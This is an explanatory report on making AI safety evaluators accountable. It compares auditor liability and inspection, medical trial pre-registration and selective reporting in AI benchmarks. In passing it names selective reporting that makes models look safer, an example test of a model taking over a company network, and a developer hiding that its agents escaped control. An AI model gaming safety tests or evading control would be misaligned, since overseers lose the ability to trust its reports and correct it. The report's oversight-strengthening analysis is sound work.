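Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under a 1934 act, is broader. It covers misleading statements connected with any purchase or sale of securities, including a clean opinion on ordinary annual accounts. But investors must prove that the auditor knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976, in a case against the accounting firm Ernst & Ernst, that negligence is not enough. In 1994 it also barred private suits against those who merely assist someone else's fraud. Since 1995 investors have had to set out specific facts that point strongly to knowledge or recklessness before they can demand an auditor's internal documents, where such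 facts are usually found.

Some suits go ahead anyway. Applefeld and Jensen (2026), whose law firm represents investors, describe three in *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the U.S. Securities Laws*, including one against KPMG. KPMG completed a clean audit of Silicon Valley Bank 14 days before the bank collapsed in 2023. Investors sued over KPMG's audit reports, which were included in documents the bank had used to raise nearly $8 billion. In June 2025 a judge let the case go ahead because the investors alleged that KPMG knew of serious problems and left them out of its reports. The court has not yet decided whether the allegation is true. KPMG has rejected similar criticism from a Senate investigation as "misguided and erroneous".

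Investors sued the accounting firm BDO over its clean opinions on AmTrust, an insurer whose accounts contained large errors. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 2023, calling BDO's reports "so general" that a reasonable investor wouldn't depend on them. The court reversed itself in October 2024, reasoning that by certifying its compliance with PCAOB standards, BDO had told investors they could rely on the accounts. AI evaluators have no equivalent standard to certify against, so a court could more easily dismiss their reports as too vague for anyone to rely on.

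In 2025 Deloitte agreed to pay $34 million to settle a suit that had run since 2020. The suit concerned its clean audit opinions on a company that had counted on tax credits for finishing nuclear reactors on time. Investors said the company knew it couldn't meet the timetable. The settlement was less than one day's revenue for Deloitte's American business.

### Inspecting the auditors

Lawsuits start after investors have lost money, but inspections can make bad audits more likely to be exposed before a company collapses. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the job of inspection to the PCAOB, a non-profit body under the SEC's supervision. Accounting firms must register with it before they may audit listed companies. It sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes violations.

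The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it has at least 100 listed clients, and otherwise at least once every three years. Inspectors pick a sample of audits, mostly the ones that look riskiest, and read the auditor's working papers. They record a "Part I.A" deficiency if the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte that the accounts may still be right in such cases.

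Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits that had such a deficiency, by year of inspection:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
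| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He notes that the recent trend pointed to a combined rate of 14% to 17% for 2025. The PCAOB published no study to explain the much lower figure, though it had published one for a smaller improvement the year before. Firms can also privately ask the board to remove findings from a draft report. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and neither body has said whether they stayed out of decisions about EY.

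Kramer admits that he is speculating. The two smaller firms also improved. Inspectors still found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). So the inspectors have not stopped looking, though they could still have gone easier on the biggest firms. An outsider can't tell, because fewer faults in the inspectors' reports, as in any clean report, could mean that the audits are better, that the inspectors are missing more, or that somebody is removing what they find. By law, the PCAOB must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months.

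Firms that fail badly can lose their registration. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*, describes Zhen Hui, a small Hong Kong firm whose inspected audits had all been deficient. In July 2026 the PCAOB revoked its registration, barred its managing partner, and fined the two of them $60,000. In three audits, Zhen Hui had checked its clients' sales against invoices the clients had produced, without evidence that the clients had provided the services or received the money. It had also issued six audit reports without the required review by a second accountant. The firm and the partner can both apply to return after two years.

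### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB still has these powers, but its political position is weak. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, and only the Senate's changes to the bill prevented this. Kramer writes that the SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. The SEC can replace board members partly because in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had protected them from dismissal without good cause.

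Enforcement has fallen too. The PCAOB completed 37 cases in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and penalties over audits halved to $17.6 million, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Applefeld and Jensen found that the SEC brought no cases against audit firms in 2025, compared with seven against auditors in 2024. In August 2026 the PCAOB announced plans to close its office for investors' concerns, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

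The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants "sensible, efficient oversight", and the old board did punish some paperwork violations that had harmed no investor. In November, the new board approved a $350 million budget for 2027 and a five-year strategy that focuses enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC must still approve the budget. Focusing on proven damage saves money, but it gives up much of discipline's advantage over lawsuits, which is that a regulator can punish a bad audit before it hurts anyone.

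### What an AI evaluator risks today

An AI evaluator that issues a careless clean report risks little beyond its reputation. It has no licence that could be revoked, no inspector reads its working papers, and even the White House accord sets no standards for auditors.

Evaluators face some risk of liability under ordinary negligence law. Someone who suffered a physical injury could argue that the evaluator had taken on the job of protecting people like them. Product certifiers have faced such claims. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. People who lose only money have a harder time recovering it, because American courts are reluctant to hold a report's writer liable for negligence to everyone who might read it. Any victim would also have to show that a better test would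 have prevented the harm, which is difficult if the evaluator had no power to stop the model's release.

An evaluator that lies faces greater legal risk. It could be sued for fraud, and a commercial evaluator could also face action by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims. In 2014 TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, agreed to pay $200,000 after the commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual checks. The commission has much less power over genuine non-profits. Government testers face even less risk, because American law bars most misrepresentation claims against federal agencies.

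Contracts may further reduce AI evaluators' liability risk, but Brundage and colleagues report that developers negotiate each one separately and outsiders rarely see them. Consulting contracts in other fields often cap damages at the size of the fee, state that only the client may rely on the report, and require the client to pay the consultant's costs if somebody else sues. The SEC does not consider an auditor independent if its client has agreed to cover the cost of the auditor's negligence, but no such rule applies to AI evaluators.

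Published caveats also act as disclaimers. When the British government set up AISI in 2023, it wrote that the goal was not to designate any system as "safe". That honestly describes what a short test can show, but it also makes it hard for anyone to claim later that they reasonably relied on AISI's results as a guarantee.

The evaluator's clearest legal duty is to the developer, which can sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement if the evaluator publishes too much. Hardly anyone can sue if it publishes too little, so L is close to zero for a misleading clean report and may be large for a candid one. The chance of exposure is probably low as well, because a danger that a test missed may not appear for years, and investigators may never trace the harm to a particular model.

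### When a developer sells shares

Securities law can make a developer's own safety statements riskier. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on June 1, 2026. The risk section of the later public version is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

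Once a company sells shares under a registration statement, Section 11 makes it liable to buyers for any important falsehood in that document, even an innocent one. Unlike its auditor, the company cannot defend itself by showing that it investigated carefully. Rule 10b-5 also covers what the company says elsewhere, so a safety report or a chief executive's interview could become evidence in a shareholder suit. The rule already applies to sales of private shares, but a listed company has far more investors who can sue together.

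Long warnings give a company some protection, since investors who were warned of a risk, even human extinction, can hardly claim that the company hid it. But a company can mislead investors by describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. The federal appeals court that covers California has let suits go ahead on this ground against Google's parent company and Facebook, both over problems with users' data. A developer would risk a similar suit if it wrote that its agents "could" escape its control when it knew they already had.

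Securities law is designed to protect investors and protects the public only incidentally. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A hidden test result matters under securities law only if a reasonable investor would care about it. A result showing that a model could help to make a weapon probably meets that test, because it raises the risk of lawsuits and new regulation, but evidence that a model slowly makes its users lonelier might not. The law also punishes misleading statements more readily than silence, so a cautious lawyer may advise a listed developer to publish less about safety.

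Section 11 could also apply to evaluators, because it covers accountants and other professionals who agree to be named as having prepared or certified part of a registration statement. If a developer quoted an evaluator's report in its registration statement and named the evaluator as the source, the evaluator would face much the same liability as an auditor. The developer would first need the evaluator's written consent, which a small non-profit would be unwise to give.

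### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit whose standards would need final government approval, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. NTIA collected similar suggestions from the public in its inquiry into AI accountability, including boards that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published reviews of audit quality.

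They also want the evaluators themselves to set up an accreditation programme, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, because few teams have expertise in every danger.

The PCAOB's method would suit AI testing quite well. Its inspectors check whether the auditor had enough evidence, which they can do without proving that the accounts are false. An AI inspector could take a sample of evaluations and check which version of the model the evaluator tested, how much effort went into elicitation, and whether the report left out any runs. The inspector would not need to know whether the model was dangerous. There are so few evaluators that a couple of dozen inspectors might be enough, but they would have to come from the same small pool of specialists and would often be judging former colleagues.

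The PCAOB's recent history shows how quickly a new administration can replace an inspector's board. The same could happen to an AI inspector, and either camp might distrust the new members. The inspector could make quiet interference easier to spot by publishing how many findings its staff proposed and how many the board removed.

### Safe harbours and insurance

A safe harbour protects people who follow stated rules from certain lawsuits or penalties. Brundage and colleagues want one for good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that the auditor follows established best practices. An evaluator that used accepted methods and disclosed the limits of its work would then not be liable for honestly missing a danger, but one that hid a result would lose the protection. Without the condition, the safe harbour would also protect careless evaluators.

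A safe harbour for developers is riskier. An early version of California's bill SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. A certificate that protects a developer in court is worth a lot of money, so developers would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

Damages also deter an evaluator only up to the amount it can pay. An evaluator with $20 million in the bank loses the same $20 million whether a court awards $50 million or $5 billion. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims and give the insurer a reason to examine the evaluator's methods. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is about insuring developers. They want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require explicit AI cover from developers that sell to the state.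 Evaluators would need a separate policy for their own mistakes, and an insurer with almost no past claims to study might charge more than a non-profit could afford.

### Would liability drive evaluators away?

Liability might well drive AI testers away. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act removed credit-rating agencies' exemption from liability under Section 11. The agencies immediately refused to let companies use their ratings in registration statements. SEC rules required those ratings in the documents for certain bonds backed by loans, so that part of the market froze, and within days SEC staff allowed companies to leave the ratings out. METR and Apollo Research have less money than those large, profitable agencies and could switch to other research.

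Accounting firms accept liability under Section 11 because the law guarantees them customers and they can charge for the risk. AI evaluators have no guaranteed customers, and METR doesn't charge developers. Making evaluators liable in the same way, without guaranteeing them paying customers, would probably reduce their number, and the commercial firms that remained would be the ones that most need developers' business.

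Liability could also make reports defensive. An evaluator that can be sued for missing a danger, but not for a false alarm, has a reason to warn of danger whenever it is unsure. The extra false alarms would give optimists good reason to doubt the true ones. Evaluators afraid of being sued could also qualify their reports so heavily that nobody learns anything from them.

The better reply is that liability doesn't have to cover honest mistakes. Rule 10b-5 already spares auditors who were merely negligent. A similar rule for AI would hold evaluators liable for claiming tests they did not run, hiding results, or ignoring obvious signs that a developer had given them the wrong model. Few honest evaluators would leave the field because of such a rule. A weaker reply is that pessimists want more caution from testers, and that a specific qualification is useful. A statement such as "we did not test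 the model without its safeguards" is useful, but three pages of general disclaimers are much less so.

Inspection could deal with the carelessness that such a narrow rule leaves unpunished. Inspectors can also criticise an alarm raised without good evidence, which injured people would never sue over, so inspection should appeal to optimists more than liability does. Liability for negligence could come later, starting with large consultancies that charge for their opinions and can buy insurance against getting them wrong.

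## Pre-registration: stating the test before the result

To tell whether an evaluator left out unwelcome runs, an inspector has to compare the evaluator's report with its original plan. Pre-registration puts that plan on record before anyone knows the results, in a public, dated statement of what the evaluator will test, how, and what would count as each possible result.

In medicine the word covers several commitments, and researchers can keep one of them while breaking the others:

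- Registering a trial tells the public that it exists, so its sponsor cannot quietly bury it.
- Fixing the outcomes and analysis stops the researchers from looking at the data first and then choosing the measure on which the drug did best.
- Reporting the results means publishing what happened even if it disappoints the sponsor.
- Peer review before data collection lets outside experts criticise the plan while the researchers can still change it. Journals call such articles Registered Reports and promise to publish them however the study turns out.

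Peer review before the results are known seems to make a large difference. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of 152 ordinary psychology articles supported the hypothesis they tested, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Part of the gap may exist because researchers save Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

### Twenty chances to succeed

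Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a treatment that did nothing would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 95% chance of failing on any one outcome, as it should. If a trial measures k independent outcomes, the chance that the drug fails on all of them is 0.95^k, so

P(at least one false success) = 1 − 0.95^k

If there is no real effect and each outcome is tested independently at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% with one outcome, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. A company that measures twenty outcomes and publishes only the best one can therefore mislead readers even if every number it publishes is correct.

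Outcomes in real trials overlap. A patient whose mood improves probably sleeps better too, so testing twenty overlapping outcomes gives a useless drug less than a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one. But false successes also tend to occur together, and they seem to confirm each other.

Naming one main outcome in advance brings the chance of a false success back to 5%. Researchers can also demand stronger evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a limit of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes. With twenty independent outcomes, that limit cuts the chance of at least one false success from 64% to about 10%, but the trial needs more participants to detect a real effect.

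Researchers can also choose which patients to exclude, when to stop the trial and how to count patients who drop out. Trying different choices until one gives a significant result is called "p-hacking", and people can do it without noticing.

### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine on depressed teenagers. In this trial, known as Study 329, doctors randomly assigned 275 patients to take paroxetine, a placebo or an older antidepressant for eight weeks.

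The plan named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and paroxetine did not significantly beat the placebo on any of the eight. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion*, used company documents released in lawsuits to show that the company had tested at least 19 more outcomes. Paroxetine did better than the placebo on 4 of the 27. If the drug had no effect and the outcomes were independent, it would still have a 75% chance of succeeding on at least one.

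A company document from 1998 warned that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that paroxetine had not been shown to work. The 2001 journal article called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective" for teenagers with major depression.

Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*, following the original plan and using patient records that GSK had made available. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. They also counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, against at most two on the placebo. The 2001 article had listed five such patients on paroxetine, under the heading "emotional lability".

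Two of the reanalysts had worked on lawsuits over paroxetine, and the original researchers denied that they had misreported the trial. The count of suicidal behaviour depends partly on how a reader classifies doctors' notes, but the finding on depression leaves much less room for judgement because the company had chosen the outcomes before the trial.

The Study 329 researchers wrote their plan before they had results. But doctors who read the article couldn't see the plan, so they couldn't know that the successes the article reported were on different outcomes from those the company had planned to test.

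### The law and the journals

In 1997 Congress ordered a public register of trials of drugs for serious diseases. The register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but many companies ignored it or entered as little information as they could. Then the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish a trial that started after July 1, 2005 unless its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Between May and October 2005 the number of registered trials rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000.

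A 2007 law extended compulsory registration to most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. It also required sponsors to post results, generally within a year of collecting the main data, and allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day.

### What registration changed

The best measure of the original problem comes from the FDA, which sees a company's trials and their plans whether or not a journal publishes them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the agency's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them.

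The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and reported only three as failed or doubtful. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the published trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The published articles overstated the drugs' benefit by about a third on average. The drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all the trials, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real effect.

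*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and food supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards, when researchers had to declare that outcome in the public register.

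Registration may not explain all of this striking drop, because other things also changed between the two periods the study compares. Ordinary heart treatment improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and earlier researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. Kaplan and Irvin did find one sign that registration mattered. About half of the later trials reported a significant benefit on some outcome other than the main one, so without registration, researchers could have presented many of these trials as successes.

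### Who checks the register

A register helps readers only if somebody compares it with the published article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at Oxford did this for every trial in five leading medical journals for six weeks in late 2015. Only nine of the 67 trials reported exactly the outcomes their researchers had promised. In the rest, researchers left out promised outcomes or added new ones without saying so, on average more than five new ones per trial.

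The team wrote to the journals about the other 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Some editors and researchers replied that the team had misread plans or was complaining about trivial changes. Many of the changes were probably innocent, and COMPare accepted any change declared in the paper. But these journals had promised to enforce registration, and for most of the trials they had either missed the undeclared changes or allowed them.

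Sponsors also break the rule on posting results. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under American law. Sponsors posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% by the end of the study. The FDA had not fined anyone by then. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed.

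### When the tester hopes to find nothing

A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, and careless methods often hide one, so the company has some reason to run the trial well. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, and careless testing makes that result more likely.

Testers can reasonably differ over which tools to give a model, how long to let it work, how many attempts to allow and how to score the answers. Suppose that a model is dangerous and that 60% of the reasonable set-ups would show it. A tester who picks one set-up at random gets a reassuring result 40% of the time. A tester who tries five independent set-ups and reports only the lowest score gets a reassuring result unless all five show the danger:

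1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%

If the tester instead commits to reporting the highest of the five scores, it misses the danger only when all five set-ups miss it, which happens about 1% of the time (0.4^5). But it also raises more false alarms. If each set-up wrongly flags 5% of safe models, the chance that at least one of the five flags a given safe model is 23%, as with five outcomes in a drug trial.

The table applies these figures to a pessimist who starts out thinking that the model is 40% likely to be dangerous.

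| What the tester reports | Chance of missing a danger | Chance of a false alarm on a safe model | Pessimist's doubt after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set-up, chosen in advance | 40% | 5% | 22% |
| The lowest of five | 92% | almost 0% | 38% |
| The highest of five | 1% | 23% | under 1% |

Real set-ups resemble each other, so the true differences would be smaller. Even so, a clean report is very weak evidence if the tester may have withheld four other results. Optimists object for the same reason when an evaluator tries twenty scenarios and publishes only the one in which the model misbehaved.

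### Selective reporting in AI

The clearest evidence that AI companies report selectively comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having users vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

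Such versions can score differently by luck alone. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, their scores differed by 17 points, and four other models ranked between them. The site's operators disputed the size of the effect and said they had openly described their policy on private testing. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete in the same ranking.

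Companies on Chatbot Arena choose their highest score to look capable. No comparable study has found a developer choosing its lowest score on a test of danger. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests related to chemical and biological weapons, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) say only that similar problems might arise in future safety testing. But they note that some developers publish results only for a model with its safeguards on, which can make the model look safer than it is.

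Readers often can't easily tell whether a company changed a test to improve it or to get a more favourable result. For its report on the model o3, OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory procedures from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, to make it "harder and more realistic". McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test. But models score lower on harder tests, and a low score on this one makes a model look safer. A dated plan would show whether OpenAI chose the harder version before or after seeing how o3 did on the easier one.

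### PREP-Eval, step by step

*PREP-Eval* sets out what Carro, Burnell and colleagues believe is the first full protocol for AI evaluations that includes pre-registration. The protocol has six phases. Suppose, for example, that an evaluator wants to know whether Model M can take over a company's computer network without human help.

1. Goals. The evaluator writes down why it is testing, who will use the answer and what would count as success. It might define success as control of the main server in at least one of ten runs.
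2. Design. It compares the available tests, chooses one, gives its reasons and decides how to analyse the results. It might choose a network with active defenders, because readers doubted earlier results from undefended ones.
3. Plan. It sets a timetable and budget, asks colleagues for comments, and files the plan in a repository that records the date. The filing can be public or private.
4. Data collection. It makes a few trial runs, repairs any faults and records each change. Then it carries out the ten full runs.
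5. Analysis. It looks for anything odd, performs the analysis it planned and works out how uncertain the result is. If Model M fails all ten times, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence.
6. Conclusions. It states what it found, reviews what went wrong, and files a final report beside the plan with an explanation of every departure from it.

The evaluator may return to an earlier phase as long as it records doing so. Carro and colleagues prefer a public filing because outsiders can then ask for changes to the plan. Such requests would be awkward for an evaluator that had secretly finished its test before filing.

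Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on six examples, mostly studies that other people had already published. The examples show that evaluators can fill in the forms, but not that doing so makes results more accurate. Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and they doubt that it covers everything a large developer must do for its most advanced models. It also fits poorly with uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. Those studies matter a great deal for assessing the risk of biological weapons, where the fear is that a model will help a novice.

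### What governments recommend

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American testing centre CAISI, published a draft guide called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary advice on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer scores. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

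According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators following the draft should begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should say whether the benchmark measures the ability itself or only something related to it, and prevent cheating, such as models looking up the answers online. In their report, they should state how uncertain each score is and claim no more than the benchmark can support.

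Neither NIST's announcement nor Smith's summary mentions pre-registration, but an evaluator that followed this advice would already have written much of a plan. It would only need to file a dated copy before the test began.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has added its own guide for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* tells them to specify what they are measuring before they develop or run a test. If they adjust prompts or scoring along the way, they should record what they changed, why, and what difference it made. The guide leaves uplift studies and most questions specific to AI agents to other documents. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft about uplift studies ("SI" is the Trump administration's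 term for AI).

### Registering experiments on AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that experiments on AI models should be registered because they are so cheap to rerun. A psychologist has to recruit and pay more volunteers to try another version of an experiment, but with an AI model each version takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can search through hundreds before publishing one. Some economists see no point in registering these experiments, since anyone who doubts a result can repeat them. But readers can rerun only the published version, and they can't see the ones the researcher tried before it.

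Vaccaro measured how much such choices matter by testing AI models for anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked results to show that AI models share the human bias, lack it or have its opposite.

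Researchers using Vaccaro's template must state the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on computing and the rules for handling refusals. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A researcher could lie about this, but the lie would be on record and easier to expose.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a cleverer way to prove that nobody has already run the test. The method is for scientists who use AI models as instruments, for example to sort documents. The scientist refines an analysis on current models, then registers it with rules for which future models qualify. The final analysis runs on the first qualifying model released after registration, so nobody can have tuned the analysis to that model.

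Researchers looked for combinations of prompts and settings that would lead AI models to a false finding on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether AI had written 100 reviews of scientific papers from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the second, models read food diaries and judged which of two days had fewer calories. The later day should have fewer about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations on 20 models from four companies. A combination that produced a false finding on one model failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second.

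They then registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven combinations that had misled on the previous model failed on it. Someone registering on a random day in the period they studied would typically have waited ten days for a new model.

Chance accounts for much of this. On the diary task, only about a quarter of valid results were false findings by the researchers' definition, so any combination had roughly a three-in-four chance of not producing one on the next model. The protocol therefore removed nearly all the advantage of searching for a favourable method. It did not prevent the false findings that would have occurred without any searching, in roughly one in four results.

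Pre-registration needs changing for tests of dangerous abilities, because people want to know about a particular model rather than whichever one comes out next. An evaluator could register now how it will test a developer's next release, but the set-up that brings out an ability in one model may fail to do so in its successor. In a safety test, that failure would look like evidence that the successor lacks the ability.

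### Does anyone register tests of danger?

Some academic groups now register tests of AI models. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage that AI agents do while carrying out tasks, named its test models and froze its software and criteria before running any of the models. Researchers sometimes register uplift studies with human volunteers too, as is the custom in medicine.

Developers and evaluators do not seem to have adopted pre-registration for their own dangerous-capability tests, at least in public. Carro and colleagues note that AISI said in 2024 it used pre-registration to work faster while maintaining quality. But AISI does not appear to publish its plans before the results, so they help its staff more than its readers.

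Developers publish some thresholds in advance. OpenAI, for example, defined "Critical" cyber risk before it tested the Astra models. But the definition describes abilities and leaves OpenAI to decide after testing which scores would demonstrate them.

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to be more specific. In an invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, about what a novice would get, on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would call for more tests. The developer can't then dismiss a score of 70% by deciding that the test was too easy. McCaslin and colleagues' standard doesn't require developers to do any of this, only to state truthfully whether they set the threshold before or after the test and whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong.

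### Tests that leak

An evaluator can publish most of a test plan without revealing the questions, which must stay secret from attackers and from developers who might train on them. Readers mainly need to know how many questions there are, how the evaluator will score them, which versions of the model it will test and what result would count as alarming. NIST already runs a testing programme in which developers know the scoring method but never see the data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme begins with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it does not yet deal with dangerous abilities.

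The evaluator can also seal the secret part by publishing its hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. The evaluator publishes the hash before the test and the file later, and anyone can check that they match. Adding random text to the file first, known as salting, stops people from guessing its contents. *SlowLab* (2026), a test of AI agents that run simulated experiments, used hashes to lock 167 files, and its software would not start if any of them had changed. But *SlowLab* left the registration documents out of the lock and recorded their hashes only afterwards.

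An evaluator could still cheat by sealing ten plans and opening only the one that suited the results. To prevent this, a register would have to show how many plans each evaluator had filed for a model and open all of them after a fixed period. Plans too dangerous ever to publish could go to a government institute, which would confirm that the evaluator had followed them.

### Elicitation that has to adapt

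Good testers adjust a test as they learn from it. If a model fails because it misunderstood the instructions, they rewrite them, and if it runs out of time, they give it more. A plan that fixed every prompt in advance would prevent this and make the test less sensitive, which a pessimist especially wants to avoid.

A plan can commit the evaluator to a certain amount of effort without specifying the prompts. The evaluator might promise to spend at least 200 hours of staff time, try at least three different sets of tools, stop only after a week without improvement, and report the highest score along with the number of attempts. Vaccaro's template also allows plans in stages, with rules for moving between them. For instance, if a model gets fewer than 20% of the answers right in a trial run, the researchers give it more background material, and if it gets more than 90% right, they switch to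 harder questions.

Evaluators who depart from their plan can declare it. *norregel* (2026), a test of how well AI models know the figures in Norwegian law, lists 13 deviations. One is that its list of models went online only after the tests had finished, though before any results were public. Other studies attach stricter consequences to deviations. Under the rules of *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a single recorded deviation reduces every claim in the study to "descriptive only", as happened with its fourth experiment. If researchers repair the test software after a model has run, *No Task Fails Every Time* requires them to start that part again with a different model.

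Such strict rules would be a mistake in a test for danger. If an evaluator thinks of a new approach on the last day and the model breaks into the network, the evaluator should report it even though it was unplanned, because the model has still done it. An unplanned change that makes a model look safer deserves much more suspicion, because a model's failure shows only that one approach didn't work.

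Optimists may fairly object that an evaluator who tries enough approaches will eventually get an alarming result through luck or a fault in the test. The evaluator can respond by registering the approach that produced the result and running it again, preferably on a newly built network. A test like Zero Energy is quick and cheap to repeat, unlike a drug trial, which takes years.

### Plans made in a hurry

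Evaluators may have less than a week with a new model, and writing a new plan for each release could use up much of that time. Carro and colleagues consider their protocol unsuitable for very short timelines.

But evaluators mostly run the same kinds of test on each model, so they could write one standing plan for each danger and file a page of changes for each release. The form that Thomas and colleagues recommend has eight fields. Filing itself takes minutes. The *norregel* plan went online at 16:18 on October 16, 2026, and the first attempt at a run began less than 13 minutes later.

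A registration date alone proves little about an AI test, because a researcher could run the test in the morning, register it at lunch and announce the results in the afternoon. This would be harder with a drug trial, where recruiting patients takes months and leaves hospital records. An outside evaluator can avoid the problem simply by filing its plan before the developer gives it access, since the developer's records will show when access began.

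A developer has access to its own model from the start, so its registrations can't be checked this way. Someone would have to inspect its computer logs for earlier runs of the same test, which requires at least the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

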